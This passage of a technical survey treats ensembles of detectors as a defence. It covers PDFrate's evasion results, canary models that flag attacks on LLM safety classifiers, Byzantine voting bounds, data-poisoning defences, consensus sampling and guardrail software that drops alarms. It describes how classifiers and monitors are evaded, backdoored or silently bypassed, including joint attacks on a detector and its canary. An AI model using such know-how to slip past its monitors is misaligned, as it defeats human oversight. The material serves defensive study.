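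Trees tend to agree on files that resemble their training data. On unfamiliar files they extrapolate differently, because each tree learned from different data and features. Smutz and Stavrou compared 25 of the trees on nine kinds of attack and found none that was always better or always worse than the rest.

PDFrate classified 100,000 documents from a real network, 273 of them malicious. A version trained on Contagio, a public collection of 10,000 documents, marked 1.6% of the harmless documents as uncertain. A version trained on more than 100,000 documents from a university marked 0.46% as uncertain.

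For the evasion tests, Smutz and Stavrou used attacks from two earlier studies, with 100 documents for each. The "mimicry" attacks make a malicious document look more like harmless ones, and "hidden" attacks place malicious content inside a harmless document. The results for the Contagio version were:

| Attack | Passed by a majority vote | Passed with the uncertain class | Marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
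| Mimicry, attacker knows the features | 72% | 2% | 96% |
| Mimicry, also knows the type of classifier | 85% | 7% | 93% |
| Mimicry, also knows the training data but not the classifier | 74% | 10% | 90% |
| Mimicry, knows all three | 95% | 33% | 67% |
| Hidden script | 97% | 30% | 70% |
| Hidden program | 99% | 77% | 23% |
| Hidden PDF document | 100% | 93% | 7% |

Against the university version, no hidden script or hidden program passed, but 81% of the hidden documents did. PDFrate did not unpack the part of the file that contained the hidden document, so the trees had no evidence of it and most agreed on the wrong answer. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden document and submitted it separately, both versions flagged it with scores above 97%.

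Part of the improvement in the table comes from a stricter threshold. Agreement depends only on v, so an ordinary alarm at 25% of the votes would stop the same attacks. The uncertain class also separates doubtful files from clear ones. On the network traffic, the university version classified 328 documents as malicious with high agreement, and 273 of them (83%) were malicious. An ordinary alarm at 25% would have raised 783 alarms, 35% of them real, without separating the clear cases from the doubtful ones.

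Operators can adjust the required agreement. These are the results for the university version, with mimicry by an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but not the training data:

| Agreement required | Uncertain range of votes | Harmless documents marked uncertain | Attacks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0% | 84% |
| 10% | 45–55% | 0.06% | 69% |
| 30% | 35–65% | 0.26% | 12% |
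| 50% | 25–75% | 0.46% | 7% |
| 80% | 10–90% | 1.27% | 0% |

The zero in the last row applies to attacks whose designers did not know about the uncertain class. An attacker who knew about it would aim for less than 10% of the votes. Smutz and Stavrou thought attacks that follow a classifier's decision boundary were impractical against random forests because the boundaries are so complex. However, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had already developed methods for computing evasions of tree ensembles in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), and found forests that recognise digits "extremely susceptible" to them.

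### Which differences between members matter

Smutz and Stavrou also tested whether disagreement within other kinds of ensemble could reveal evasion. They started with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws one boundary between harmful and harmless files. An attack that exploited this boundary lowered the estimated probability that a file was harmful to 8.9% on average, so a review class based on that score would have missed most of the attacks.

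They then built ensembles of 100 such machines. When each machine used all the features but learned from a random part of the training data, the ensemble flagged none of the attacks as malicious or uncertain. When each used a random tenth of the features, the ensemble flagged 99 of 100 documents from one version of the attack and 92 of 100 from another, and it classified 93 of 100 harmless documents as harmless. The attacks had targeted a single machine, so an attack designed for the ensemble might do better.

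The share of features given to each machine needed careful tuning. With 12.5%, the machines rarely disagreed about attacks, and the ensemble recognised only five attacks from one version and one from the other. With 5%, the machines disagreed about almost everything, so the ensemble recognised nearly all the attacks but cleared only 2 of 100 harmless documents.

Smutz and Stavrou trained a random forest to detect Android malware using the Drebin collection, leaving out one of 20 malware families at a time and testing on it. On average, the forest marked 75% of the left-out family uncertain and called another 8% malicious. Drebin's original detector, a support vector machine, caught 51%. The comparison favours the forest because it flagged or marked uncertain 4.9% of harmless apps, compared with about 1% flagged by the original detector.

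The forest mostly missed two malware families. One was hard to detect at all with Drebin's features. The second was easy to detect when the training data included examples of it, but without them it was too unlike other malware to split the forest's vote.

### Canary detectors for language models

The forest's trees all examine the same features, whereas a canary detector can be an entirely separate model. Leong tested canaries in a June 2026 paper, since revised. The main detector was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, trained to recognise harmful prompts. An automated attack altered 100 harmful prompts, and 49 of them ended with a score below the alarm threshold of 0.5, including two that had been below it before the attack.

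Leong compared the main detector's scores with those of up to three canaries. A canary raised an alarm if its score differed from the main detector's by more than it did on 95% of unaltered inputs.

| Canary | Inputs that passed the main detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 49 | 37 (75.5%) |
| Text-Moderation, the best single canary | 49 | 46 (93.9%) |
| Both of these | 49 | 48 (98.0%) |
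| These two and Google's ShieldGemma | 49 | 48 (98.0%) |

With random changes of equal length to the same 49 prompts, Llama Guard raised an alarm on only 6 (12.2%), which suggests that the alarm is not just a reaction to strange text. Random changes probably left the main detector's score high in most cases, so the two detectors still agreed. Disagreement was clearly higher under attack than under random changes in all three pairs that included the main detector, but in none of the three pairs of canaries.

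Extra canaries also add false alarms, which can reach 10% of harmless inputs with two canaries and 15% with three. Leong did not lower each canary's false-alarm rate to compensate, so the second canary's two additional detections might disappear if the total false-alarm rate were held constant.

Differences in architecture between the canary and the main detector explained only 1.1% of the variation in disagreement, and the best canary, Text-Moderation, has the same architecture and size as the main detector. Four models are too few to rule out an effect, but the result suggests that a canary can reveal an attack on a similar model if the attacker has not also targeted the canary.

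Leong also tested directly for transfer, which is common between image classifiers. None of 50 prompts that evaded DeBERTa changed Llama Guard's output from harmful to harmless, though this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Llama Guard still failed to flag 12 of the 49 inputs in the main test. A canary can miss an attack without transfer if it never classified the unaltered prompt as harmful. In another test, with canaries closely related to the main detector, 14 of 40 canary scores were below 0.5 after the attack, but 12 of those were already below 0.5 before it. A canary therefore has to detect ordinary attacks well and also resist attacks on the main detector.

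General-purpose language models can do both to some extent. Here an alarm meant that the canary scored a prompt at 0.5 or more while the main detector scored it lower. An any-alarm ensemble would block the same prompts. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 prompts (84%) and raised false alarms on 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. The larger gpt-5.1 flagged 46 and raised 6 false alarms, at about nine times the cost. Most of the general-purpose models Leong tested gave about the same scores with and without the alteration, presumably because they judged the underlying request. They were less reliable in other languages, and gpt-4o-mini's detection rate fell to 63% on Spanish prompts.

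### Attackers who know about the canary

In the main test, the attacker ignored the canaries. Leong also tried an attacker with full access to both the main detector and the canary. For this test, the two were versions of a larger DeBERTa model saved at different stages of the same training. The attacker got 11 of 20 prompts past both, but at least one of the models had already let some of these through in their original form. Of the 13 prompts that both models had first flagged, 6 got past both.

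These results may underestimate the attacker, because Leong's search did not combine the information from the two models correctly. They also apply only to closely related models. A different architecture hardly affected disagreement in the main test, but it is unclear whether it would help against an attacker who targets both models together, because the study did not include a joint attack on DeBERTa and Llama Guard.

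Another attacker tried to lower the main detector's score while keeping the two scores close together. These aims conflict when the canary's score stays high, because every reduction in the main score widens the gap. The main detector still flagged 14 of 20 prompts after this attack, and in most of those cases its score had settled at about 0.75. But when the test was repeated with another pair of models, the main detector flagged only 3 of 10. The outcome also depends on how much weight the attacker gives to disagreement, so operators cannot count on the level of protection seen in the first test.

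These results come from one author, one main type of attack and small samples. The error range is 62% to 85% for Llama Guard's 75.5%, and 34% to 74% for the 11 of 20. The revised paper lists nineteen corrections. An earlier version misidentified the main detector as a larger model and reported no false alarms in 1,000 for both gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.1. It also treated high canary confidence as protection against transfer, which Leong no longer claims. Leong says the main findings about canaries still point in the same direction.

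### When the detectors agree

Two detectors can agree because both are right. In a trial with gpt-4o-mini as the main detector and OpenAI's gpt-4.1 as the canary, Leong found that the two disagreed on only 1 of 50 harmful prompts. Both models judged most of the prompts harmful. A low rate of canary alarms may therefore mean that the main detector is working well.

But it may also mean that an attack has fooled both. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, with failure correlation r. Among the attacks that the main detector misses, the canary catches a share of

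0.9 (1 − r).

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, the second catches 90% of the attacks the first misses when their misses are unrelated, 63% when the misses have a correlation of 0.3, and 45% when it is 0.5. The share falls further if an attacker concentrates on inputs that both detectors miss. New kinds of attack may also weaken many detectors at once, as Young's new prompts did to all ten guard models. If the guards miss the same prompts, comparing their verdicts produces no warning.

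A canary can also stop working without producing an error. Leong had three reasoning models, which generate hidden intermediate text before they answer, score 100 prompts with a limit of 16 tokens (pieces of text) per response. All three used up the limit on hidden text and returned no scores. Leong's software recorded these empty responses as the highest risk, which caused false alarms, but if it had recorded them as harmless, the canary would never have raised an alarm. With a limit of 500 tokens, the models scored at least 99 of the 100 prompts. Operators should therefore treat a missing score as a failure of the canary, not as a judgment about the prompt.

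### The cost of the uncertain class

An operator who measures ordinary disagreement on a narrow sample will underestimate it. Creative writing, program code and long conversations can look unusual to a detector without being harmful. Leong's main detector gave 62% of harmless creative-writing prompts a score above 0.5. Leong also ran a monitor that tracks changes in one detector's scores over time. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4% on uniform traffic to 23% on a mixture of harmless sources, and setting the threshold on representative traffic reduced it to 3%. That monitor does not compare detectors, but a disagreement threshold also depends on the harmless traffic used to set it.

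Even a small uncertain class can consist almost entirely of harmless inputs. In Smutz and Stavrou's network test, the university version marked 455 harmless documents as uncertain and none of the 273 malicious ones. Reviewers would have found no malicious documents among the 455, because this traffic contained no successful evasions.

With one attack per 10,000 inputs, and assuming that every attack is an evasion of the kind Leong tested, a million prompts would give:

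| Canary | Attacks flagged, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time at twelve an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, with the threshold at 5% | 76 | 50,000 | 0.15% | 4,170 hours |
| gpt-4o-mini | 84 | 7,000 | 1.2% | 590 hours |

Few operators could have people review either number of inputs. An automatic second check is more realistic, and it can be slow or expensive because it runs on few inputs. If it costs 100 times as much per input as the first check and covers 0.46% of inputs, it adds 46% to the total cost. For malware, Smutz and Stavrou suggest dynamic analysis of the uncertain files.

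The operator must also decide whether to hold an input back while it awaits review. Holding it back stops an attack but delays harmless users, much as a false alarm would. If the operator lets it through, the review can only reveal an attack after it has happened. An e-mail filter can quarantine a message for an hour, but someone waiting for a chatbot's answer will notice a delay of a few seconds.

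Reviewed inputs are useful for training. Smutz and Stavrou took another 10,000 documents from the same network and picked the 200 that the Contagio version had marked uncertain or malicious. Adding only these to the training data, with correct labels, reduced the share of harmless documents marked uncertain from 1.6% to 0.21%. Adding all 10,000 reduced it to 0.18% but required labeling fifty times as many documents. Both retrained versions did slightly worse on malicious documents, and 14 of the 273 fell below half the votes but stayed in the uncertain range.

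Attackers can also provoke disagreement deliberately. An attacker who sends 1,000 harmless inputs a day on which the detectors disagree takes up about 83 hours of review time, and a real attack may wait in the queue behind them. If the operator responds by narrowing PDFrate's uncertain range from 25–75% to 35–65%, the share of mimicry attacks that pass rises from 7% to 12%. Leong added attack text to 20 harmless prompts and got no alarms from gpt-5.1, but the true alarm rate could be as high as 17%, and the text was not designed to cause alarms.

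Leong recommends alerting only on sustained disagreement, which would reduce the effect of isolated odd inputs. But this rule would miss an attacker who prepares an evasion on copies of the detectors and submits it once. Limiting how many reviews one account can trigger protects the review queue better, unless the attacker has many accounts.

Retraining on uncertain inputs gives attackers another opportunity, because they can guess which of their submissions are likely to enter the training data. Smutz and Stavrou saw no obvious way to exploit this, but they thought an attack that did would be important. Hiding the exact scores makes such guesses harder and also slows the search for an evasion.

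## Outvoting and identifying a compromised detector

A detector is compromised when an attacker has changed its training data, parameters, code or output so that it no longer works as its maker intended. A fooled detector still works as intended but gives the wrong verdict on an input that an attacker has prepared. To fool a detector, an attacker may have to search for a new input for every attack, whereas compromising it once can let many attacks through.

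Compromise can take several forms:

- Poisoned data: the attacker adds, removes or relabels training examples, and the detector learns to miss certain attacks.
- Hidden trigger, also called a backdoor: the detector behaves normally except on inputs that contain a pattern the attacker chose. Poisoned data can plant such a trigger.
- Altered parameters or code: the attacker changes the finished detector, for instance through a false update.
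- Suppressed output: the detector recognises an attack, but its alarm never reaches the combiner.

*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of component failure. In a fail-stop failure, a component stops working in a way that other components can detect. In a Byzantine failure, a component can behave in any way, and may act together with other faulty components. A compromised detector can fail in the Byzantine way, since it can keep returning plausible verdicts and be wrong only when the attacker needs it to be.

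### What two members can and cannot settle

An operator may want to get correct verdicts despite a compromised detector, notice that something is wrong, or find out which detector is responsible. These goals require different numbers of detectors.

With two detectors, an operator can notice a disagreement but can't tell from the verdicts alone which detector is wrong. If A raises an alarm and B does not, B may have missed an attack, or an attacker may have silenced it. But A may also have raised an ordinary false alarm, or an attacker may have made it flag harmless inputs. The operator can decide in advance to block any input that either detector flags, but that only determines what happens to the input.

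A third member can settle the conflict if at most one of the three is wrong. With real detectors this is a strong assumption, because honest members make mistakes too. If three independent members each miss 10% of attacks, a given honest member will be the only one to miss an attack 8.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). One such miss is weak evidence of compromise. Twenty misses in a row on attacks that both others flagged would be very strong evidence, at least if the attacks were of different kinds. If they were all alike, the member might just be bad at detecting that kind.

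### Why outvoting f members takes 2f + 1

Suppose that up to f of n members are compromised, and that a trusted combiner blocks an input when at least k members raise an alarm. The rule has to withstand two kinds of interference:

- The compromised members all raise an alarm on a harmless input. They cannot block it by themselves if k ≥ f + 1.
- The compromised members all stay silent on an attack. The n − f honest members can still block it by themselves if k ≤ n − f.

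Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, or n ≥ 2f + 1. With exactly 2f + 1 members, the only suitable threshold is f + 1, a majority. Schneider also gives 2f + 1 as the number of server copies needed when copies can fail in arbitrary ways, because a majority of the outputs then stay correct after f failures. If failed copies only stop responding, f + 1 copies are enough, since any copy that still answers is right.

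For servers, this guarantee relies on every working copy giving the same correct output. Detectors don't meet that condition, so a majority of honest members can still return a wrong verdict. The table shows what one compromised member does to an ensemble of three, if each honest member independently misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs:

| Rule | No compromised member | One always silent | One always raising an alarm |
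|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | 0.1% missed, 3.0% false alarms | 1% missed, 2.0% false alarms | 0% missed, 100% false alarms |
| Majority | 2.8% missed, 0.03% false alarms | 19% missed, 0.01% false alarms | 1% missed, 2.0% false alarms |
| All-must-alarm | 27.1% missed, 0.0001% false alarms | 100% missed, 0% false alarms | 19% missed, 0.01% false alarms |

Under the any-alarm rule, a compromised detector that stays silent removes only its own protection, but one that always raises an alarm can block everything. Constant alarms would be easy to notice, though an attacker who only wants to stop a service for an hour may not care. The all-must-alarm rule has the opposite weakness, since one silent detector keeps the whole ensemble from raising an alarm.

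The majority rule prevents one member from deciding the outcome alone, but a silent member still raises the miss rate to 19%, almost twice that of a single honest detector. This is because both honest members now have to catch an attack for it to be blocked. Adding members reduces the miss rate. With five members, one of them silent, the majority rule misses 5.2% of attacks. An operator who expects at most one compromised member among five could block at two alarms, which would reduce misses to 0.4%. But a member that always raises an alarm would then bring the false-alarm rate to 3.9%.

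### Agreement without a trusted combiner

Some detectors have no common combiner. For example, several computers on a network might each run a detector and have to agree whether to cut off a suspicious machine. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that reaching agreement this way can require more members than using a common combiner, because a compromised member can report different verdicts to different recipients.

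With three members, a single compromised one can prevent agreement. Suppose B and C must both act on A's verdict. B receives "harmful" from A, but C reports to B that it received "harmless". Either C sent a false report or A sent two different verdicts, and B cannot tell which. If C is the compromised member, then A is honest and B must act on "harmful". Since both situations look the same to B, it must always act on what A sent it. For the same reason, C must always act on what it received from A. A compromised A can therefore send "harmful" to B and "harmless" to C, and the two honest members will act differently.

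Adding a fourth member, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the other two what A sent them, then take the majority of their three reports. If D passes on a false report, B and C still hold two correct reports each. If A sends contradictory verdicts, B, C and D all hold the same three reports and reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues proved that coping with f compromised members requires at least 3f + 1 members in total, and that their method works with that number.

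The method needs many messages. Spreading one member's verdict takes 9 messages among four members, so spreading all four verdicts takes 36. With seven members, enough to cope with two compromised ones, the total is 1,092.

The 3f + 1 requirement disappears if members' messages carry unforgeable signatures. C could not misreport A's verdict, and if A sent contradictory verdicts to B and C, B and C could expose A by comparing the signed messages. Signatures let honest members agree on what each member reported, but a compromised member can still sign a false verdict, so outvoting f false verdicts still takes 2f + 1 members.

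Operators can also have one set of servers agree on the order of requests and another process them, as Yin, Martin and colleagues describe in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*. Their design tolerates faults in up to half of the servers that process requests, compared with a third of all servers in earlier designs. For detectors, this would mean running the compute-heavy models on 2f + 1 machines and using cheaper machines to exchange messages.

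### Copies built to react differently

Voting works only if an attacker cannot compromise most members in the same way. N-variant systems prevent this by design for certain attacks. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) run two or more versions of a program that behave identically on normal inputs but differ in a property that an attack depends on. One component copies each input to all the versions, and a monitor compares their behavior.

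In one pair of versions, every memory address starts with a 0 in the first and a 1 in the second. Some attacks take over a program by making it read or write at a particular address. Any address the attacker chooses is invalid in one of the two versions, which then crashes. The monitor detects the crash before either version can change a file or send a reply, and restarts both. In another pair, each version puts its own tag in front of every instruction, so code that an attacker injects will lack the right tag in at least one version.

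Even an attacker who knows both versions cannot find an address that is valid in both, so the protection does not depend on secrecy. Cox and colleagues build versions whose blind regions do not overlap for a whole class of attacks. This supports the joint-evasion claim much more strongly than the hope that separately developed detectors will fail on different inputs.

The guarantee covers only that class. Attacks that use relative addresses get past the address pair, and attacks that reuse code already in the program get past the tag pair. An attacker who can overwrite part of an address without touching its first bit may also succeed. Putting two protections into the same pair of versions can weaken both, so combining n protections safely may take n + 1 versions.

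Comparing the versions also produces false alarms when their outputs differ for innocent reasons. In an early prototype that ran the versions on separate machines, a time stamp or network address on a web page could trigger a false alarm. Cox and colleagues then moved the comparison into the operating system, which gives both versions the same answers to their requests. Running the address pair on a lightly loaded web server increased the response time from 2.35 to 2.77 milliseconds. On a fully loaded server, the pair handled about half as much traffic as a single copy.

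A malware detector that opens hostile files could use this method to protect its own program from takeover. The method would not help against evasion, because both versions contain the same detection model and would let the same disguised file through.

An operator can also limit the damage from an unnoticed compromise by regularly replacing running copies with fresh ones. Polinsky, Martin and colleagues combine such renewal with N-variant systems for web applications, and let administrators trade security against running costs. Renewal removes changes to a running program, but a model trained on poisoned data will have the same weakness when it restarts.

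### Separate training data

A poisoned training example can affect every member that learns from it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit this by training each member on its own part of the data:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only the content of that example.
2. One member trains on each part, without access to the others.
3. The members vote, and the verdict with the most votes wins.

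Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If a member switches from the winning verdict to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. With two possible verdicts and an odd number of members, the result is certain to survive

⌊(a − b) / 2⌋

added or removed examples, where a is the number of votes for the winning verdict, b is the number for the other, and the brackets mean rounding down.

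Suppose 36 of 51 members call a file harmful and 15 call it harmless. The formula gives ⌊21/2⌋ = 10. If ten poisoned examples each flip a different member's vote, the count becomes 26 to 25 and the file is still blocked. An eleventh example could reverse the verdict. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers only five altered examples.

This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, even if the attacker knows the rule that assigns them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers hidden triggers if the attacker can plant them only through training data. It does not cover an attacker who changes a model after training or finds inputs that fool an uncompromised one.

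The cost is accuracy, because each member sees only a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples against which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and protected:

| Data | Members | Average accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated |
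|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of members, which favors using many. But adding members makes each one weaker, and on the harder tasks they disagreed so much that the guarantee shrank. Nine poisoned photographs are only 0.018% of the 50,000 in the training set, so the method offers little protection when the task is hard and attackers can contribute data freely.

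*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the earlier guarantee by training several members on each example, according to a fixed plan. There may be little room for further improvement by voting alone. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioning comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that an unproven conjecture holds and the members use the most data-efficient way of learning.

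Keeping ensemble members separate requires care even when preprocessing the data. Levine and Feizi started from a published training procedure that scaled images using statistics calculated from the whole training set. They recalculated these statistics separately for each part of the training set, because otherwise one poisoned example could have influenced every member.

They also tested a version in which all members learn general features from every image, but each is trained on only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the vote tolerated 392 changed labels. However, this guarantee assumes that the shared images are clean. Detectors built on one pretrained model also gain accuracy from a shared source, and they likewise depend on that source being clean.

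Partitioning the training data lets an ensemble withstand poisoning but does not detect it. Members that are right only 56% of the time disagree constantly, so a vote of 26 to 25 may result from an attack or from ordinary errors, and a defender cannot tell from the vote which members learned from poisoned examples.

### Consensus among models that generate answers

Voting needs a small set of possible verdicts, but a language model can answer a question in countless ways. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends outvoting to this case. Its method produces answers rather than detecting attacks, but it deals with the same problem of not knowing which member is compromised.

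The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method picks a model at random, has it produce a candidate answer y, and calculates the probability that each of the k models would have produced y. It then accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects y, it tries again, up to R attempts in total. If every attempt fails, it abstains, returning no answer.

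Suppose there are three models and s is 2. A compromised model assigns a probability of 0.3 to an answer with a hidden security flaw, while the two safe models each assign it 0.0001. The method accepts that answer only 0.1% of the times it comes up. If the three models assign an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.025 and 0.03, the method accepts it 90% of the times it comes up.

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set of harmful answers, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose there are three models, s is 2 and R is 10. If the two safest models each produce a harmful answer once in a million times, the limit is one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. Nobody has to define "harmful" in advance. However, the guarantee is only relative to the safest models' risk, so if they often give harmful answers to some question, the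 limit is useless for that question.

The number of abstentions depends on how much the models overlap. Let Z be the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each answer. Z is 1 if all the models are identical and 0 if that average is zero for every answer. The chance of abstaining after R attempts is (1 − Z)ᴿ. With ten attempts, that is 11% at Z = 0.2 but 90% at Z = 0.01. More attempts reduce abstentions but weaken the guarantee in proportion. This is a serious obstacle because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even harmless language models may overlap very little. Two models can agree completely and still word their answers differently.

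Choosing s has much the same effect as choosing a voting rule. With s = 1, the smallest probability decides, so every model has a veto and one compromised model can force the method to abstain, just as one detector can block everything under the any-alarm rule. With a larger s, an attacker needs fewer compromised models to get a harmful answer through. To exploit a hidden trigger, an attacker would have to plant it in more than k − s models. Jailbreaks are a harder problem because one prompt often works on many models, including the supposedly safe ones.

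*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) criticises the original method for abstaining too often, and points out that compromised models can make it less likely to accept safe answers by giving them a very low probability. Its variant never abstains. If all R attempts fail, it keeps the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the largest sum of the n − s highest probabilities assigned to it by the n models. The variant requires that fewer than half of the models be unsafe.

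The limit on its risk has two parts:

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × (risk of the fallback answer).

The paper treats the second part as negligible, which is reasonable when the number of attempts is large compared with 1/Z. But with ten attempts and an overlap of 0.01, the method would use the fallback 90% of the time, and its risk would depend mainly on an answer that had failed the original test. Using the fallback instead of abstaining therefore gives up much of the guarantee when the models overlap least.

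When a later check finds that an answer was harmful, the variant also treats the model that gave that answer the highest probability as a suspect and stops using it for similar tasks. This could remove a compromised model, but it depends on a reliable check, which the original method was meant to avoid needing.

### Dormant triggers and shared suppliers

Comparing the members' verdicts can't reveal a hidden trigger until an attacker uses it, because the compromised member gives normal verdicts on everything else. It may agree with the others for years. When the trigger appears, members that don't respond to it may raise an alarm, but the operator sees a single split vote that looks like an ordinary miss or an evasion.

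An attacker can also compromise several detectors through a source they share. Schneider's count of 2f + 1 assumes that each failure affects only one copy. An attacker can break that assumption by poisoning a data set that several developers use, altering a pretrained model they build on, or corrupting one supplier's update. Two of an ensemble's three detectors could then respond to the same trigger, and a majority vote would override the uncompromised detector when it disagreed.

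A small risk that all the detectors share can outweigh their separate risks. Suppose each of three detectors has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least two are compromised is then 0.03%. If an attacker also has a 0.5% chance of compromising a supplier that all three depend on, that figure rises to 0.53%, about eighteen times as much. Adding two more detectors that depend on the same supplier would not bring it below 0.5%. An operator therefore has to count the separate sources of data, models and updates as well as the detectors.

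### The combiner and lost alarms

Every guarantee for a voting ensemble also assumes that the combiner works. An attacker who controls it can ignore the members' votes, however many there are. The component that distributes inputs matters just as much, because if it sends the members a harmless file in place of the real one, they will all correctly report it as harmless. Cox and colleagues list the monitor, the component that copies inputs, the tools that create the versions and the shared parts of the operating system as what their design must trust. Running several combiners removes the single point of failure but requires them to agree, which brings back the Byzantine generals problem.

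Alarms can also get lost without any attacker. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, October 2026) examined software that connects language models to safety checks. In one case, a text-pattern detector in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for such checks, correctly reported a match, but the surrounding software never turned that result into a decision to block, so the output went through. Neither a better detector nor a different voting rule would have helped.

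Liao confirmed 18 failures of this general kind in 11 groups of projects by running the software before and after a public repair:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The suspicious content was in a part of the data that the check did not read | 5 |
| A result did not lead to the intended action | 5 |
| The check relied on the wrong one of two conflicting descriptions of an event | 4 |
| The software accepted a new kind of input or output that the check did not cover | 4 |

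Fourteen of the failures affected a decision, such as whether to block an output or interrupt an agent's action. The others affected the evidence available to later checks or to people monitoring the system. Liao chose cases that could be reproduced reliably, so the numbers do not measure how common such failures are. A follow-up search through 300 recent code changes confirmed one more failure.

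For an ensemble, the effect depends on where the connection breaks. If one member's alarm gets lost, the others may still block the attack. If the software fails to pass a new kind of input to any of the members, none of them raises an alarm, so no disagreement reveals the fault. A combiner can reduce the first risk by treating a missing verdict as a failure, as with Leong's canaries that returned no scores. This does not help when a broken connection produces what looks like a normal "harmless" verdict.

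### Test inputs with known answers

Operators can find many of these faults by regularly testing the detectors on inputs whose correct verdicts are known. Unlike comparing the detectors with each other, this can show that a particular detector is wrong, and it works even if all of them are wrong at once.

Liao uses such inputs in tests called "canary contracts", which are different from canary detectors. Each test places a known, harmless marker only in the part of the data that a software change affected. It then checks separately whether the detector detected the marker and whether the system took the right action. Both checks are necessary because in the NeMo case the detector detected the marker but the system did not take the right action. In five cases that Liao examined more closely, ordinary functional tests had found nothing wrong.

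A fairly small number of tests can expose a detector that an attacker has partly silenced. Suppose a detector normally misses 10% of a set of known attacks, and an attacker suppresses half of its remaining alarms, which raises its miss rate to 55%. If the operator sends 20 of these attacks and investigates after seven or more misses, the operator has about a 98% chance of noticing the change. A healthy detector would trigger an investigation only 0.2% of the time. The operator also needs harmless test inputs, because a detector that always raises an alarm would pass every test that uses attacks.

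The tests have to follow the same path as real inputs and look like them. Otherwise they may miss a broken connection, or a compromised member may recognise them and respond correctly only during the test. Hidden triggers are hard to find even with realistic tests. A six-letter trigger has about 309 million possible forms, so random tests are very unlikely to include the right one. If an operator suspects a trigger, a replacement member built from different data and a different base model is more likely to reveal it, but only once an attacker uses it.
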